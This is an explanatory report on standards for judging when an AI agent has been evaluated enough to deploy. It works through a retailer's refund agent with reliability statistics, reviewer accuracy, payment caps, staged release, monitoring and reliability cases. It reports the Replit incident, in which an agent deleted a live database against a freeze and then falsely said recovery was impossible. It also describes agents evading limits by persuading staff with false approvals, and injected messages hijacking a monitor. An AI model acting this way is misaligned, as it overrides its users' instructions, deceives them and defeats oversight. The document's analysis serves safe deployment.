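lowest reviewer accuracy = (target − share accepted × success rate on accepted cases) / share reviewed

For a target of 92.5%, this gives (0.925 − 0.797) / 0.15, or about 85%. The retailer can then check whether its employees reach 85% on disputes, which is easier than guessing their exact accuracy. A more careful calculation would use the lower confidence bound for the accepted cases.

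The published results also need caution because their calculation treats the share of cases accepted as fixed, although the study's method specifies a bound that allows for chance variation in that share. In addition, when an agent states only a few distinct levels of confidence, few thresholds are available. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate on the development cases, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide, yet Qwen needed review in 61.9% of cases and MiniMax in 33.9%. The nearest threshold available for Qwen overshot the target by 11 points. A ten-point difference in review at a single target is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

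The share of cases under review also depends on how success is defined. About 22% of the runs contained a serious procedural fault, including some that reached a correct verdict. When the researchers counted the runs with these faults as failures, the average share under review rose from 53% to 70%.

Scale AI sells data and evaluation services to companies that build or use AI, so it has a commercial interest in persuading them that they need this kind of test. The study also covers only one kind of work and one kind of oversight. But the procedure is sound statistical practice, and the researchers reported a result that went against their expectations. They had expected that a simpler policy, sending every "indeterminate" verdict to a clinician whatever the agent's confidence, would waste reviewers' time. On average, it needed slightly less review than their own policy (48.9% of cases against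 53.0%), because indeterminate verdicts were right only about half the time.

This is encouraging for the retailer, whose plan to send all disputes to employees is a rule of the same type. Such a rule needs no confidence score, and employees can understand it immediately. It works only while disputes are the cases the agent gets wrong, so the retailer has to keep checking whether they are.

### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

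Research gives little reason to assume that reviewers will be right 90% of the time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a fault that the checks didn't reveal. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they often missed the hidden faults while feeling highly confident, because they either ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault or misread evidence of it.

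Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or once the system had been right several times. Some didn't notice that they had stopped paying attention until something went visibly wrong, as when one of them found that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist. Reviewers of an agent that is right 94% of the time will often see several correct results in a row, so they may start to check less too.

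A long record of an agent's steps doesn't ensure that reviewers will catch its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small errors with large consequences when they had to find them in a wordy list of the agent's steps. A redesigned display reduced the time they spent finding errors. Experience doesn't guarantee careful review either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

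Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether sending doubtful cases to people improves results in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Over 420 people recruited online and the model GPT-5-mini answered questions on subjects ranging from general knowledge to spotting deception. The model alone was right 68.9% of the time, and replacing its low-confidence answers with people's answers raised this to 69.3%. The gain was small because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence did not identify those questions.

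The researchers then showed people the model's two most likely answers to some of its least confident questions. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from questions the model got right. On the questions it got wrong, the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

These participants were not experts, and many of the questions were very hard. The retailer's employees know the refund policy and would probably do much better on disputes than the agent. *READY or Not* also cites a review of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The retailer should measure what its own staff add rather than assume that this average applies to them.

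The way employees review a case can greatly affect their accuracy. The 92% in the example assumes they decide disputes themselves. Suppose they instead approve or reject the agent's proposal, approving 98% of the right proposals but catching only 70% of the wrong ones. Since the agent is right in 60% of disputes, their accuracy would be 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.70, or 86.8%. That would lower the whole system's reliability from 93.5% to 92.7%. The retailer could avoid this by hiding the proposal until the employee has decided, but it would then save no time on disputes.

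To measure its reviewers' accuracy, the retailer can mix past disputes with known answers into their normal work, including some with a wrong proposal from the agent. If the reviewers get 92 of 100 right, their true accuracy could be as low as 86%. *READY or Not* recommends using this lower figure in the formula, which gives a system reliability of 92.6%.

The test should take place at the usual pace of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) observes that reviewers' capacity for oversight depends on their workload and the evidence they have. Shavit and colleagues warned that people who have to approve many actions quickly may become a "rubber stamp", and raised minimum review times as a possible remedy. The coding experiment suggests that making silent failures visible could also help. For example, a program could mark a proposed refund in red if the agent never checked the customer's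 identity, so the employee wouldn't have to find this out from the log.

### Permissions, caps and reversible actions

Preventing an agent from doing something often takes less work than proving that it won't. In the earlier example, the retailer needed about 300,000 clean runs to show that its agent exposes a customer's bank details less than once in 100,000 requests. If the order database gives the agent only the last four digits of an account number, the agent can't reveal the rest, and the retailer can replace that test with a check that no other tool returns the full number.

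Pan, Hong and Xie recommend describing an agent's work as carefully as one would for a junior employee, but restricting its access as if it were an untrusted program. Permissions and separate checks that the agent cannot waive should enforce these restrictions. For example, to limit payments to $50, the payment system itself should reject larger amounts, because an instruction in the prompt is not enough.

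A cap on payments reduces the testing needed because it limits the cost of each mistake. Suppose the retailer can accept an average loss of $1 per refund from wrong payments. If a single mistake could cost $1,000, the retailer has to show that fewer than one refund in 1,000 goes wrong, which takes 2,995 clean runs. With a $50 cap, it can accept one mistake in 50 refunds, and 149 clean runs are enough.

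| Largest possible loss per refund | Highest acceptable error rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| $100 | 1% | 299 |
| $50 | 2% | 149 |

The cap has to apply to the whole order, or the agent could get around it by splitting a refund into several payments. A daily limit on the agent's total payouts protects against widespread errors, such as an update that makes it overpay everyone. Neither limit prevents false promises or wrongly refused refunds, which also lose the retailer money and goodwill.

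The retailer can also make mistakes reversible. If it holds each payment for a day, and employees find and cancel four out of five wrong payments in that time, it can accept an error rate five times as high for the same loss. The retailer would have to measure what share of wrong payments employees actually catch, as it does for other reviews. Shavit and colleagues advise that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to undo than those that need approval beforehand. They also suggest that an agent pause after a set time until somebody allows it to continue.

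Limits make an agent less useful. With a $50 cap, an employee has to approve every refund for a coat or a coffee machine. Agents may also find ways around limits. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that is barred from an action but can send email, so it persuades a person to take the action instead. A refund agent could do this by telling a colleague in accounts that a manager had already approved a payment. The retailer should test for such messages and restrict whom the agent can write to.

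Deployers often rely on such limits. Pan and colleagues found teams that gave agents read-only access, so an agent could report a fault in a computer system but only an engineer could fix it. Other teams checked an agent's changes in an isolated copy before applying them, or gave the agent the same access rights as the employee using it.

### Shadow running

Before the agent deals with any customers, the retailer can test it on live requests without letting its actions take effect, which is called shadow running. An employee handles each request as usual, while the agent receives a copy and decides what it would do. A stand-in for the payment system records any refund the agent tries to issue but sends no money.

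Shadow running removes several of the doubts about test results, because the requests are current, arrive in their natural proportions and come from real customers. If the retailer copies one request in ten to the agent for two weeks, it collects about 500 cases. Employees have already decided all of them, so the retailer can start by reviewing the cases where the agent and the employee disagree. It should also have someone check a random sample of the cases where they agree, because both may have made the same mistake.

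An important weakness of shadow running is that the customer answers the employee, not the agent. If the agent would have asked for a photograph of the broken lamp but the employee asked for the order number, the rest of the conversation follows from the employee's question. *READY or Not* makes a similar distinction between oversight that begins after the agent has finished, which researchers can study on saved runs, and intervention that changes what happens next, which they have to test by running the whole system. Shadow running therefore suits single decisions, such as whether a claim deserves a refund, much better than long conversations.

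If the employee pays the refund before the agent looks up the order, the agent will find the request already settled, so the retailer needs to show the agent the database as it was when the message arrived. Shadow running also can't show how customers behave once they know they are writing to a machine.

### Release to a small share of customers

The next step is to let the agent handle a small share of real requests. If the retailer gives it 5% of the 8,500 requests a month that don't involve a dispute, it will handle about 425. In the example, it should fail on about 6% of these, or 26. If it failed twice as often as expected, the retailer would have 26 more failures a month, compared with 530 more after a full release.

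The retailer should choose the customers at random. Volunteers may be more patient than other customers, and selecting easy requests would make the agent look better than it is. Random choice also lets the retailer compare the agent's results with those of employees handling the same kinds of request in the same weeks.

A stopping rule sets in advance which results will end the trial. The retailer could stop after the first failure of the most severe kind, such as a payment to an impostor. For ordinary failures, it needs a rule that allows for some bad luck. Suppose an employee checks each of the first 100 requests, which takes about a week, and the retailer stops the trial at the twelfth failure.

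| True failure rate | Chance of stopping within 100 requests |
|---|---|
| 6% (as expected) | 2% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 15% | 84% |
| 20% | 99% |

The rule rarely stops a trial that is going as expected and almost always stops one that is going very badly. Checking the count after every request does not make a false alarm more likely, because the limit applies to the total for all 100 requests. But an agent that fails 10% of the time, far more often than expected, would probably pass. The retailer should therefore increase the agent's share in stages, perhaps to 25% and then to all eligible requests, and set a new limit for each stage.

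A small release reveals very little about rare harms. The retailer receives about 20 claims a month from impostors, so in a 5% release the agent might handle only one. A month without a payment to an impostor would be almost no evidence that the agent can detect them, so the retailer still needs the targeted tests described earlier.

Some deployers instead limit who can use the agent at first. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed often released an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes did less harm there and experts were nearby. About half of the deployed agents in the survey served mainly employees. The retailer could let its own employees use the agent for their personal orders, but employees know the return rules and would write clearer requests than most customers.

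### Monitoring after release

An agent that passes every stage can still get worse later. Customers change what they ask for, couriers change the format of their tracking data, and fraudsters learn what works. Engineers call these changes drift.

Complaints are a poor measure of the agent's mistakes, because customers who receive too much money rarely complain and impostors never do. The retailer should therefore keep checking a random sample of the requests that the agent settles alone. Pan and colleagues found two teams that did something similar. An AI judge scored each response, and experts reviewed those with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores.

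If employees check 50 settled requests a week and the agent fails on 6%, they should find three failures on average. Finding six or more in a week could easily be bad luck, since it would happen about 8% of the time. If the failure rate has doubled, they should find about 24 failures in four weeks instead of 12, and an unchanged rate would produce that many only about once in a thousand times. The retailer should therefore add up results over several weeks before judging ordinary errors, but act on a severe one immediately. It can also watch figures that need no checking by hand, such as the average refund or the share of requests the agent passes to employees.

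An AI monitor could read all of the agent's logs. Shavit and colleagues point out that this may double the cost of running the system if the monitor uses the same model as the agent. A malicious message that takes control of the agent may also take control of the monitor when it reads the log, and the incident would then go unreported.

### Which changes call for new tests

Pan, Hong and Xie argue that deployers should record every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. *READY or Not* distinguishes changes that need only a new calculation from those that require running the agent again. The retailer might apply these rules as follows.

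| What changes | What the retailer should do |
|---|---|
| Required reliability, or the cost of a review | Recalculate from existing results |
| Employees who review, or how they see cases | Measure the reviewers' accuracy again |
| Definition of success | Grade the saved runs again, if the logs contain what the new definition needs |
| Mix of customer requests | Reweight the results, and add tests for new kinds of request |
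| Refund policy | Correct the answer keys and run all refund and dispute cases again |
| A tool, such as the payment system | Run the cases that use the tool, including faults and timeouts, and a sample of the rest |
| Prompt | Run the main test set again, because a new sentence can affect any request |
| Model | Repeat all the tests, choose any confidence threshold afresh, and start again with a small release |

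If the retailer raises its target and picks a different confidence threshold, it also needs fresh held-out cases to confirm the choice.

Repeating all the tests for a new model is expensive, so the retailer may want to postpone the change until it has time to run them. One of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept older models running alongside newer ones because an upgrade could break its agent. A retailer that buys its agent from a vendor can postpone the change only if the contract allows it to stay on the old version.

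### What deployers do in practice

Most deployers seem to limit how much their agents do on their own. In the 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had set out the sequence of work in advance instead of letting the agent plan freely. Agents that served outside customers often had the tightest restrictions, with fixed sequences of actions and compulsory approval at critical points.

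These figures come from small samples. Sixty people answered the question about steps, and only 31 answered the one behind the finding that 74% of deployed agents rely on human evaluation. The interviews also covered only agents that had reached real users, so they can't show whether projects with looser controls failed more often. They show what surviving projects have in common, but don't prove that short sequences and human checks made those projects succeed.

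*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two more recent VentureBeat surveys about a riskier practice, letting agents change code or live systems after automated checks alone. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents said they allowed this for some changes or were working towards it within a year. In August, the figure was 56%, including 32% who already allowed it, but only for certain low-risk agents or changes. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

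The 19-point fall in one month is surprisingly large and may partly reflect who answered. VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of readers and panel members who had chosen to take part, with 140 respondents in August. More of the August group had the final say over AI purchases, but the figure also fell among those people, from 88% to 61%. Plumb acknowledges that the surveys don't establish that the whole market changed, or why.

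In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations tested before release reported at least one case in the past year in which an agent or another feature built on a language model passed internal tests and then caused a failure that affected customers. The survey counted a company that released one agent the same as a company that released 50, and nobody reported how many releases went well, so the 61% is not a failure rate. Even so, it means the retailer should decide before the first release who can switch the agent off, and have enough employees available to take over its requests when that happens.

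## Competing standards of sufficient evaluation

An evaluation is sufficient when it gives a deployer enough evidence for a particular decision. If the retailer is deciding whether to let its agent handle 5% of ordinary requests for a month, with an employee checking each result, a few hundred test cases may be enough. The same results may be too weak to justify letting the agent settle every ordinary request on its own.

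A thorough evaluation can still be insufficient. If a vendor tested an agent on 50,000 questions about order status, the retailer would still not know how well it handles refunds. Sufficient evidence is also not proof, because no finite test rules out every failure. An agent may therefore fail badly even if its evaluation was good enough to justify its release.

Shavit and colleagues put "sufficient" in quotation marks and left it undefined. The literature on software and AI reliability offers at least five standards for how much evaluation is enough, and most writers combine several of them. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, favour minimum scores for agents but warn that a deployer who treats good scores as sufficient could use them to justify releasing an agent too early.

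### What the refund agent's errors cost

Suppose the retailer keeps its employees on disputed refunds and considers the agent only for the other 8,500 requests a month. The agent errs on 6.2% of these, according to the vendor's figures. Employees err on 8% when they work through the whole queue at normal speed, more than in the earlier example, where they reviewed selected cases. If an average error costs $20, the agent's errors cost about $1.25 a request and the employees' errors cost $1.60. These figures exclude wages and the price of the agent.

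Suppose that about once in 2,000 requests the agent also refunds a $5,000 furniture order that nobody returned. This adds about $2.50 to the average cost of a request. If the payment system rejects any refund above $100, the same error can cost at most $100 each time, or an average of about five cents a request.

| Who handles the requests | Cost of errors per request | Cost of errors per month |
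|---|---|---|
| Employees | $1.60 | $13,600 |
| Agent without the $5,000 fault | $1.25 | $10,600 |
| Agent with the fault and no cap | $3.75 | $31,850 |
| Agent with the fault and a $100 cap | $1.30 | $11,025 |

The fault triples the cost of the agent's errors but lowers its success rate by only 0.05 percentage points. A test of 400 requests would miss it about 82% of the time.

### A threshold met with statistical confidence

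Many deployers would start by choosing a success rate and testing until they can claim it at a stated confidence level. The READY procedure works this way, approving an oversight policy only if the lower confidence bound on held-out cases reaches the target. Rabanser and colleagues similarly propose that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a sandboxed pilot, just as aircraft must be certified before entering service.

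This approach assumes that the deployer can sample the tasks the agent will meet. Its great advantage is that the deployer sets the rule before seeing the results, so a manager keen to launch can't easily relax it afterwards. Two people with the same data will also reach the same verdict.

If the retailer sets a target of 92% success and the agent makes 62 errors in 1,000 test requests, the agent passes, because the upper bound on its failure rate is about 7.6%. With a target of 95%, it would fail, and more runs wouldn't help, because its true success rate is too low. The result therefore depends on the target, which statistics can't determine. Safety-critical industries set their targets by the consequences of failure. Aviation, as Rabanser and colleagues note, aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The retailer could likewise base its target on what errors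 cost. The agent's errors would cost as much as the employees' if the rare fault happened once in about 14,000 requests.

A single success rate also doesn't show how severe the errors are, so an agent with the $5,000 fault would pass almost any success-rate threshold. *READY or Not* allows a deployer to add a limit on losses. One option is to limit Conditional Value at Risk, the average loss across a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. Of the worst 0.1% of requests, half would involve the $5,000 fault and half an ordinary $20 error, so the average loss is $2,510. With the cap, it is $60. Under a $200 limit, the uncapped agent would therefore fail and the capped one would pass. If no oversight policy meets both the reliability target and the loss limit, READY approves none.

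The extra limit makes the threshold more sensible but harder to check. Estimating losses that come from one request in 2,000 takes thousands of runs, while estimating the average success rate takes fewer. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that once an agent's release depends on a score, people have a reason to improve the score without fixing the underlying faults.

### At least as good as the people doing the work now

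Without the agent, the retailer would rely on employees who get 8% of ordinary requests wrong. The retailer could therefore consider an evaluation sufficient once it shows that the agent does at least as well as those employees. Kalra and Paddock similarly used the death rate of American drivers as the standard for self-driving cars.

The best argument for the comparison is that turning down a better agent also does harm. If the retailer kept its employees on the work until an agent reached 99%, its customers would face 680 errors a month instead of the 530 they would face with the current agent.

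Comparing the agent with employees takes more evidence than testing it against a fixed threshold, because the employees' error rate is also uncertain. To have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the agent errs less often than employees, the retailer would have to grade about 2,600 requests from each. Showing that the agent errs on fewer than 8% of requests would take about 1,350 from the agent. The grader should also apply the same criteria to both, without knowing whether the agent or an employee handled each request.

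An employee and an agent with the same error rate can still make very different errors. An employee who misreads a new returns rule gets her own cases wrong until a colleague notices. An agent that misapplies the rule may get every such case wrong on the same day, and a fraudster who finds a way to trick it can do so hundreds of times.

Someone who favours the comparison can reply that the retailer should compare losses rather than count errors, for each kind of request and each group of customers. The uncapped agent with the fault then fails, with a loss of $3.75 against $1.60, while the capped agent passes. For a fair comparison, the retailer also has to count any wrong $5,000 refunds its employees approve.

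This reply doesn't help if the present process is bad or doesn't exist. If employees wrongly refuse one valid claim in five, an agent that matches them makes nothing worse but still gives poor service. A retailer that has never answered customers at night has no present process to compare the agent with.

### Testing in proportion to what is at stake

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. A programmer reads a coding assistant's suggestion before using it, so an inconsistent suggestion is only an annoyance, but nobody checks the work of a refund agent that acts alone. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. Shavit and colleagues' exception for low-stakes uses rests on similar reasoning.

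A deployer can use this to decide where to test more, but not when to stop. Decision theory supplies a stopping rule. Further testing is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision and the expected saving from a better decision exceeds the cost of the test.

Suppose the retailer has no cap and thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent has the $5,000 fault. The expected cost of release is 0.2 × $3.75 + 0.8 × $1.25, or $1.75 a request. That is more than the employees' $1.60, so the retailer would keep the employees. It would release the agent only if it put the chance of the fault below about 14%. The table shows how a test without a $5,000 error would change the retailer's view.

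| Test runs without the fault | Chance that the agent has it | Expected cost per request | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | $1.75 | Employees |
| 400 | 17% | $1.67 | Employees |
| 1,000 | 13% | $1.58 | Agent, narrowly |
| 6,000 | 1% | $1.28 | Agent |

A 400-run test for this fault would waste money, because the retailer would keep its employees whether or not the fault appeared. A 6,000-run test would save an expected $2,200 a month. At $1 a run, it would pay for itself in just under three months, provided the vendor doesn't replace the agent before then.

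With the $100 cap in place, the agent costs $1.25 without the fault and $1.30 with it. Both figures are below $1.60, so no test for the fault could change the decision. The retailer should spend the money on something else, such as checking that the payment system enforces the cap.

The 20% is a guess, and a manager who wanted to launch could guess 5% instead. The calculation does narrow the argument to whether the chance is above or below 14%. A more serious problem is that the $20 covers only the retailer's own costs, while an agent that refuses a valid refund takes money from a customer, who may never complain.

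Suppose a third of the agent's errors, but only a tenth of the employees', are wrongful refusals that each cost a customer another $50. Adding these losses brings the agent to $2.29 a request and the employees to $2.00, which now makes the employees the better choice. A deployer that tests in proportion to its own losses would release this agent and see no reason to test further. Counting everyone's losses solves the problem in principle, but the deployer may not know other people's losses and has little incentive to find out. The law provides some incentive, since a deployer may owe its customers a duty of care.

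### A written case that others can attack

A reliability case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is reliable enough for a stated use under stated conditions. It developed from the safety case, which industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil use to justify operating a dangerous plant. After explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the United Kingdom required operators of offshore installations to submit safety cases. Each operator had to identify its major hazards and show how it controlled them, not just follow prescribed rules.

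Some software buyers now require contractors to submit a reliability case, even with their bids. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) argues that developers should produce direct evidence that their software is dependable, because such evidence makes the claim more credible. Pan, Hong and Xie apply the idea to AI and recommend writing the case before giving a system more autonomy. Using their headings, a deployer could write the following case for the refund agent.

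| Heading | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Answer order questions, change addresses and pay refunds that policy settles |
| Operating conditions | The retailer's own customers and current policy, refunds up to $100, no disputes |
| Definition of failure | Wrong result, false promise, skipped identity check or unauthorised payment |
| Measures | Failure rate below 8% at 95% confidence, and no payment above the cap |
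| Tests | 62 failures in 1,000 held-out requests, and attempts to exceed the cap with one payment or several |
| Monitoring | Employees check 50 settled requests a week |
| Limits and renewal | Weak evidence about impostors, and new tests if the model, policy or tools change |

A case like this can support claims that no single kind of evidence would. Test runs support the claim about ordinary failures, inspection of the payment software supports the claim about the cap, and weekly checks show whether both claims still hold. A critic can challenge each claim separately. For example, someone in accounts might point out a flaw that a thousand more ordinary test requests might never reveal: the cap applies to each payment rather than each order, so the agent could still pay $5,000 in 50 instalments.

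In a good case, the conclusion is also no stronger than the evidence. Pan, Hong and Xie filled in the same headings for the Californian self-driving cars. Cruise's disengagements per mile fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%, which is consistent with real improvement. Waymo's fell by about 2%, too little to distinguish from no change, so Pan, Hong and Xie recommend continuing to monitor it rather than claiming progress. None of these results supports a claim about crashes.

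The main danger with a safety case is that people write it to get approval and stop looking for reasons to withhold approval. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people preparing it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A deployer can reduce this danger by asking somebody who gains nothing from the release to look for flaws in the case, and by listing in advance the findings that would lead the deployer to withdraw it.

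Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining different kinds of evidence raises the level of reliability that engineers can validate, but not by enough to meet the most extreme requirements. The refund agent's requirements are far lower, so a case built on combined evidence can be more useful for it. But there is no agreed formula for combining test results, software inspection and monitoring, so two competent readers may disagree about whether even an honest case is convincing. They would rarely disagree about whether the agent had met a threshold.

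### When no test before release is enough

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers can't list in advance every way an agent built on a language model can fail. It concludes that tests alone can't provide the assurance that safety-critical use demands, so deployers have to enforce limits while the agent runs. Shavit and colleagues, by contrast, would rely more heavily on such safeguards only until evaluation methods improve.

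Bensalem and colleagues want three separate checks, because the facts each one needs become available at different times. In their example, a robot visits residents in a care home. The first check compares the robot's plan with its instructions and the home's rules before it sets out. The second uses the current state of the building, and can find that a room is closed for a medical procedure. The third runs while the robot is moving, and can stop it from bumping into somebody. For the refund agent, the corresponding checks would compare the proposed refund with the policy, confirm that nobody has already refunded the order, and make sure that the payment goes out only once.

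If each of the three checks works in at least 99% of cases, all three work in at least 97% of cases (0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.97), even if their failures are related.

The weak point in the argument is that the deployer still has to find out whether each check works 99% of the time. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that no theory supplies these probabilities for agents built on language models. Deployers have to estimate them from runs, and do so again when the model changes. Much of the testing therefore shifts from the agent to the limits placed on it.

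That exchange is often good because a few lines of ordinary code that reject payments above $100 are much easier to inspect than a language model. It is less attractive when the limit itself can fail. Bensalem and colleagues cite AgentSpec, a language for writing rules that agents must obey. It stopped unsafe actions in over 90% of cases with coding agents, so up to one in ten may still have got through. Human reviewers also miss errors, particularly hidden ones.

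Limits can also remove the reason for using an agent. Bensalem and colleagues concede that a cautious enough check could make an agent safe by blocking everything it tries to do. If 30% of the retailer's ordinary refunds exceed $100, the cap sends 1,350 requests a month back to employees. The Bensalem paper is a position paper that doesn't test the design, and its claim that an agent needs at least three layers is more plausible for a robot than for a program that issues refunds. Its argument about severe failures doesn't depend on the number of layers.

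### A drafting assistant that sends nothing itself

Suppose the retailer also wants an assistant to draft letters to customers, and an employee will read and correct every draft before sending it. This looks like an easy case because no letter goes out without a person's approval.

Different standards can lead to different decisions about the same AI assistant. Suppose employees working alone make a mistake in 3% of their letters. The assistant makes a mistake in 10% of its drafts, and employees catch 60% of these, so 4% of the letters they send contain a mistake. The assistant passes a standard that requires 95% of sent letters to be correct, but fails one that requires them to contain mistakes no more often than letters written by employees alone.

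A retailer that weighs the stakes would probably go ahead. If a draft saves three minutes of work at $24 an hour, it saves $1.20 a letter. The extra mistakes, at $20 each, cost an average of $0.20 a letter. A short trial would be enough to support this decision unless it showed that the letters contain promises about money.

Someone who puts limits first would also approve, because the assistant can't send anything. This approval assumes that the employees read the drafts properly. A reliability case would need evidence of this, which the retailer could get, for example, by mixing drafts with known mistakes into the employees' normal work and checking whether they catch them. The retailer learns more from this small test than from measuring the quality of another thousand drafts.

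### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using a coding agent from Replit to build an app for SaaStr, his community for people in the software business. On the ninth day, according to SaaStr's account, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated his instructions in capital letters eleven times. The agent then falsely told him that recovery was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually.

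Most of the details come from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is poor evidence of the cause. Shavit and colleagues warn that asking an agent to justify its behaviour afterwards is likely to produce an invented explanation. The fault in the set-up is much clearer. Unknown to SaaStr, development and the live app shared a single database, so an agent meant to be working on a draft could change real records.

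A deployer would have learned almost nothing about this risk from a high success rate on coding tasks. To show at 95% confidence that the agent deletes live data in fewer than one session in 10,000, a deployer would need about 30,000 sessions without a deletion. Comparing the agent with human developers wouldn't establish whether it is reliable enough either, because people also delete databases by mistake and nobody has comparable figures for how often people and agents do it.

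Lemkin could have exposed the danger with a much smaller test, by deleting a dummy record in development and checking whether it also vanished from the live app. This takes minutes, and the result should have stopped him from giving the agent access, so a deployer who weighs the effort of testing against the stakes should run it. But people run such a test only if they suspect that the databases are connected. A reliability case might have raised that suspicion, because its author would have had to support the claim that the agent couldn't change live data. This is easier to see in hindsight, though, and an author who assumed the databases were separate could have left the claim out.

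Replit responded by limiting the agent's access. It began to separate development databases from live ones, and Tom's Hardware quotes Masad as saying that this would prevent such deletions "categorically", a claim that no test score could have justified. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published app uses another. The company also announced better tools for restoring data and a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

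Separation doesn't help when the work requires access to live data, such as correcting customers' records. The deployer can instead withhold permission to delete tables, limit how many records the agent may change in an hour, and keep backups that the agent can't reach. If employees have practised restoring a backup and would lose at most ten minutes of data, a mistake may take little more than an hour's work to repair. A deployer who tests in proportion to the stakes could then let the agent make routine corrections alone after a moderate number of tests. Someone who puts limits first would still want a person to approve every large change, because a wrong correction might go unnoticed until the good backups had been overwritten.

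### Where the verdicts differ

The table shows which decision each standard supports in the three cases, using the invented figures for the assistant and the refund agent. The last column covers an agent with unrestricted write access to live data, as in the Replit incident.

| Standard | Drafting assistant | Refund agent | Agent with access to a live database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Release if the target is 95% | Release if the target is 92%, with a separate limit on large losses | Hold back until tests show that deletions are rare enough |
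| Comparison with people | Hold back, because more letters contain mistakes | Release with the cap | No verdict, because neither error rate is known |
| Proportionate testing | Release after a short trial | Set the cap, test it and release | Separate the databases before testing further |
| Reliability case | Release if employees demonstrably catch mistakes | Release if the case survives criticism | Reject, because the case can't show that live data are safe |
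| Limits first | Release, because a person sends every letter | Release with the cap and continued checks | Withdraw the access, whatever the tests show |

Much of the disagreement arises from differences in whether deployers can sample future tasks. The retailer receives thousands of similar refund requests a month, so a threshold or a comparison with employees gives it a useful forecast. A coding agent's next instruction may be unlike any before it, so its deployer has to rely more on the limits set by the agent's permissions.

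The size of the worst loss matters just as much. Unless that loss is capped, the retailer has to know whether a one-in-2,000 fault exists. A cap allows all five standards to support release after about 1,000 test requests and an inspection of the payment software. A harm like publishing customers' medical records can't be capped this way, so an acceptable average provides little reassurance.

People may also disagree about whose losses should count. Lemkin chose to try an experimental tool, but the executives in his database did not. Comparing an agent's errors or cost with those of employees can overlook such people. If the deployer lets outsiders read its reliability case, critics can at least point out the omission.

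The hardest disagreement is about whether evidence gathered during use may replace evidence gathered before release. READY requires a deployer to confirm an oversight policy on held-out cases before release. SaaStr recommends that agents start with minimal permissions and gain more as they prove reliable. Pan, Hong and Xie would begin with tasks that a person confirms, and keep irreversible actions restricted until the controls have worked in actual use.

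Starting small makes sense when early mistakes do little harm and somebody can correct them. It still uses customers as test subjects, which is easier to defend when the mistake is a wrong delivery date than when it is a lost payment. The early work also has to include the action that the deployer wants to permit later. Watching an agent only read a database for six months doesn't show how it will use a delete command. If the agent instead proposes each deletion and a person decides whether to carry it out, 299 proposals in a row without a harmful one would support a claim that fewer than 1% are harmful. This carries little risk if the reviewer examines each proposal properly, but a reviewer who has just approved 200 harmless deletions may have stopped reading them.

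## What laws and official guidance ask of deployers

Laws and official guidance mostly leave the choice between these standards to the deployer. Some require testing and others recommend it, but they seldom specify how well an agent must perform or how many test runs are enough.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The retailer's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that screened the retailer's job applicants generally would.

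The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the rules for deployers of high-risk systems as they stood before a July 2026 amendment. A deployer must follow the system's instructions and assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system in use and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

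Article 26 doesn't require deployers to test a system before using it. An employer could follow a hiring agent's manual, assign a trained recruiter to watch it, and start using it without first testing it on past applications. Monitoring starts only once the system is in use, so the first people affected by a fault would be real applicants.

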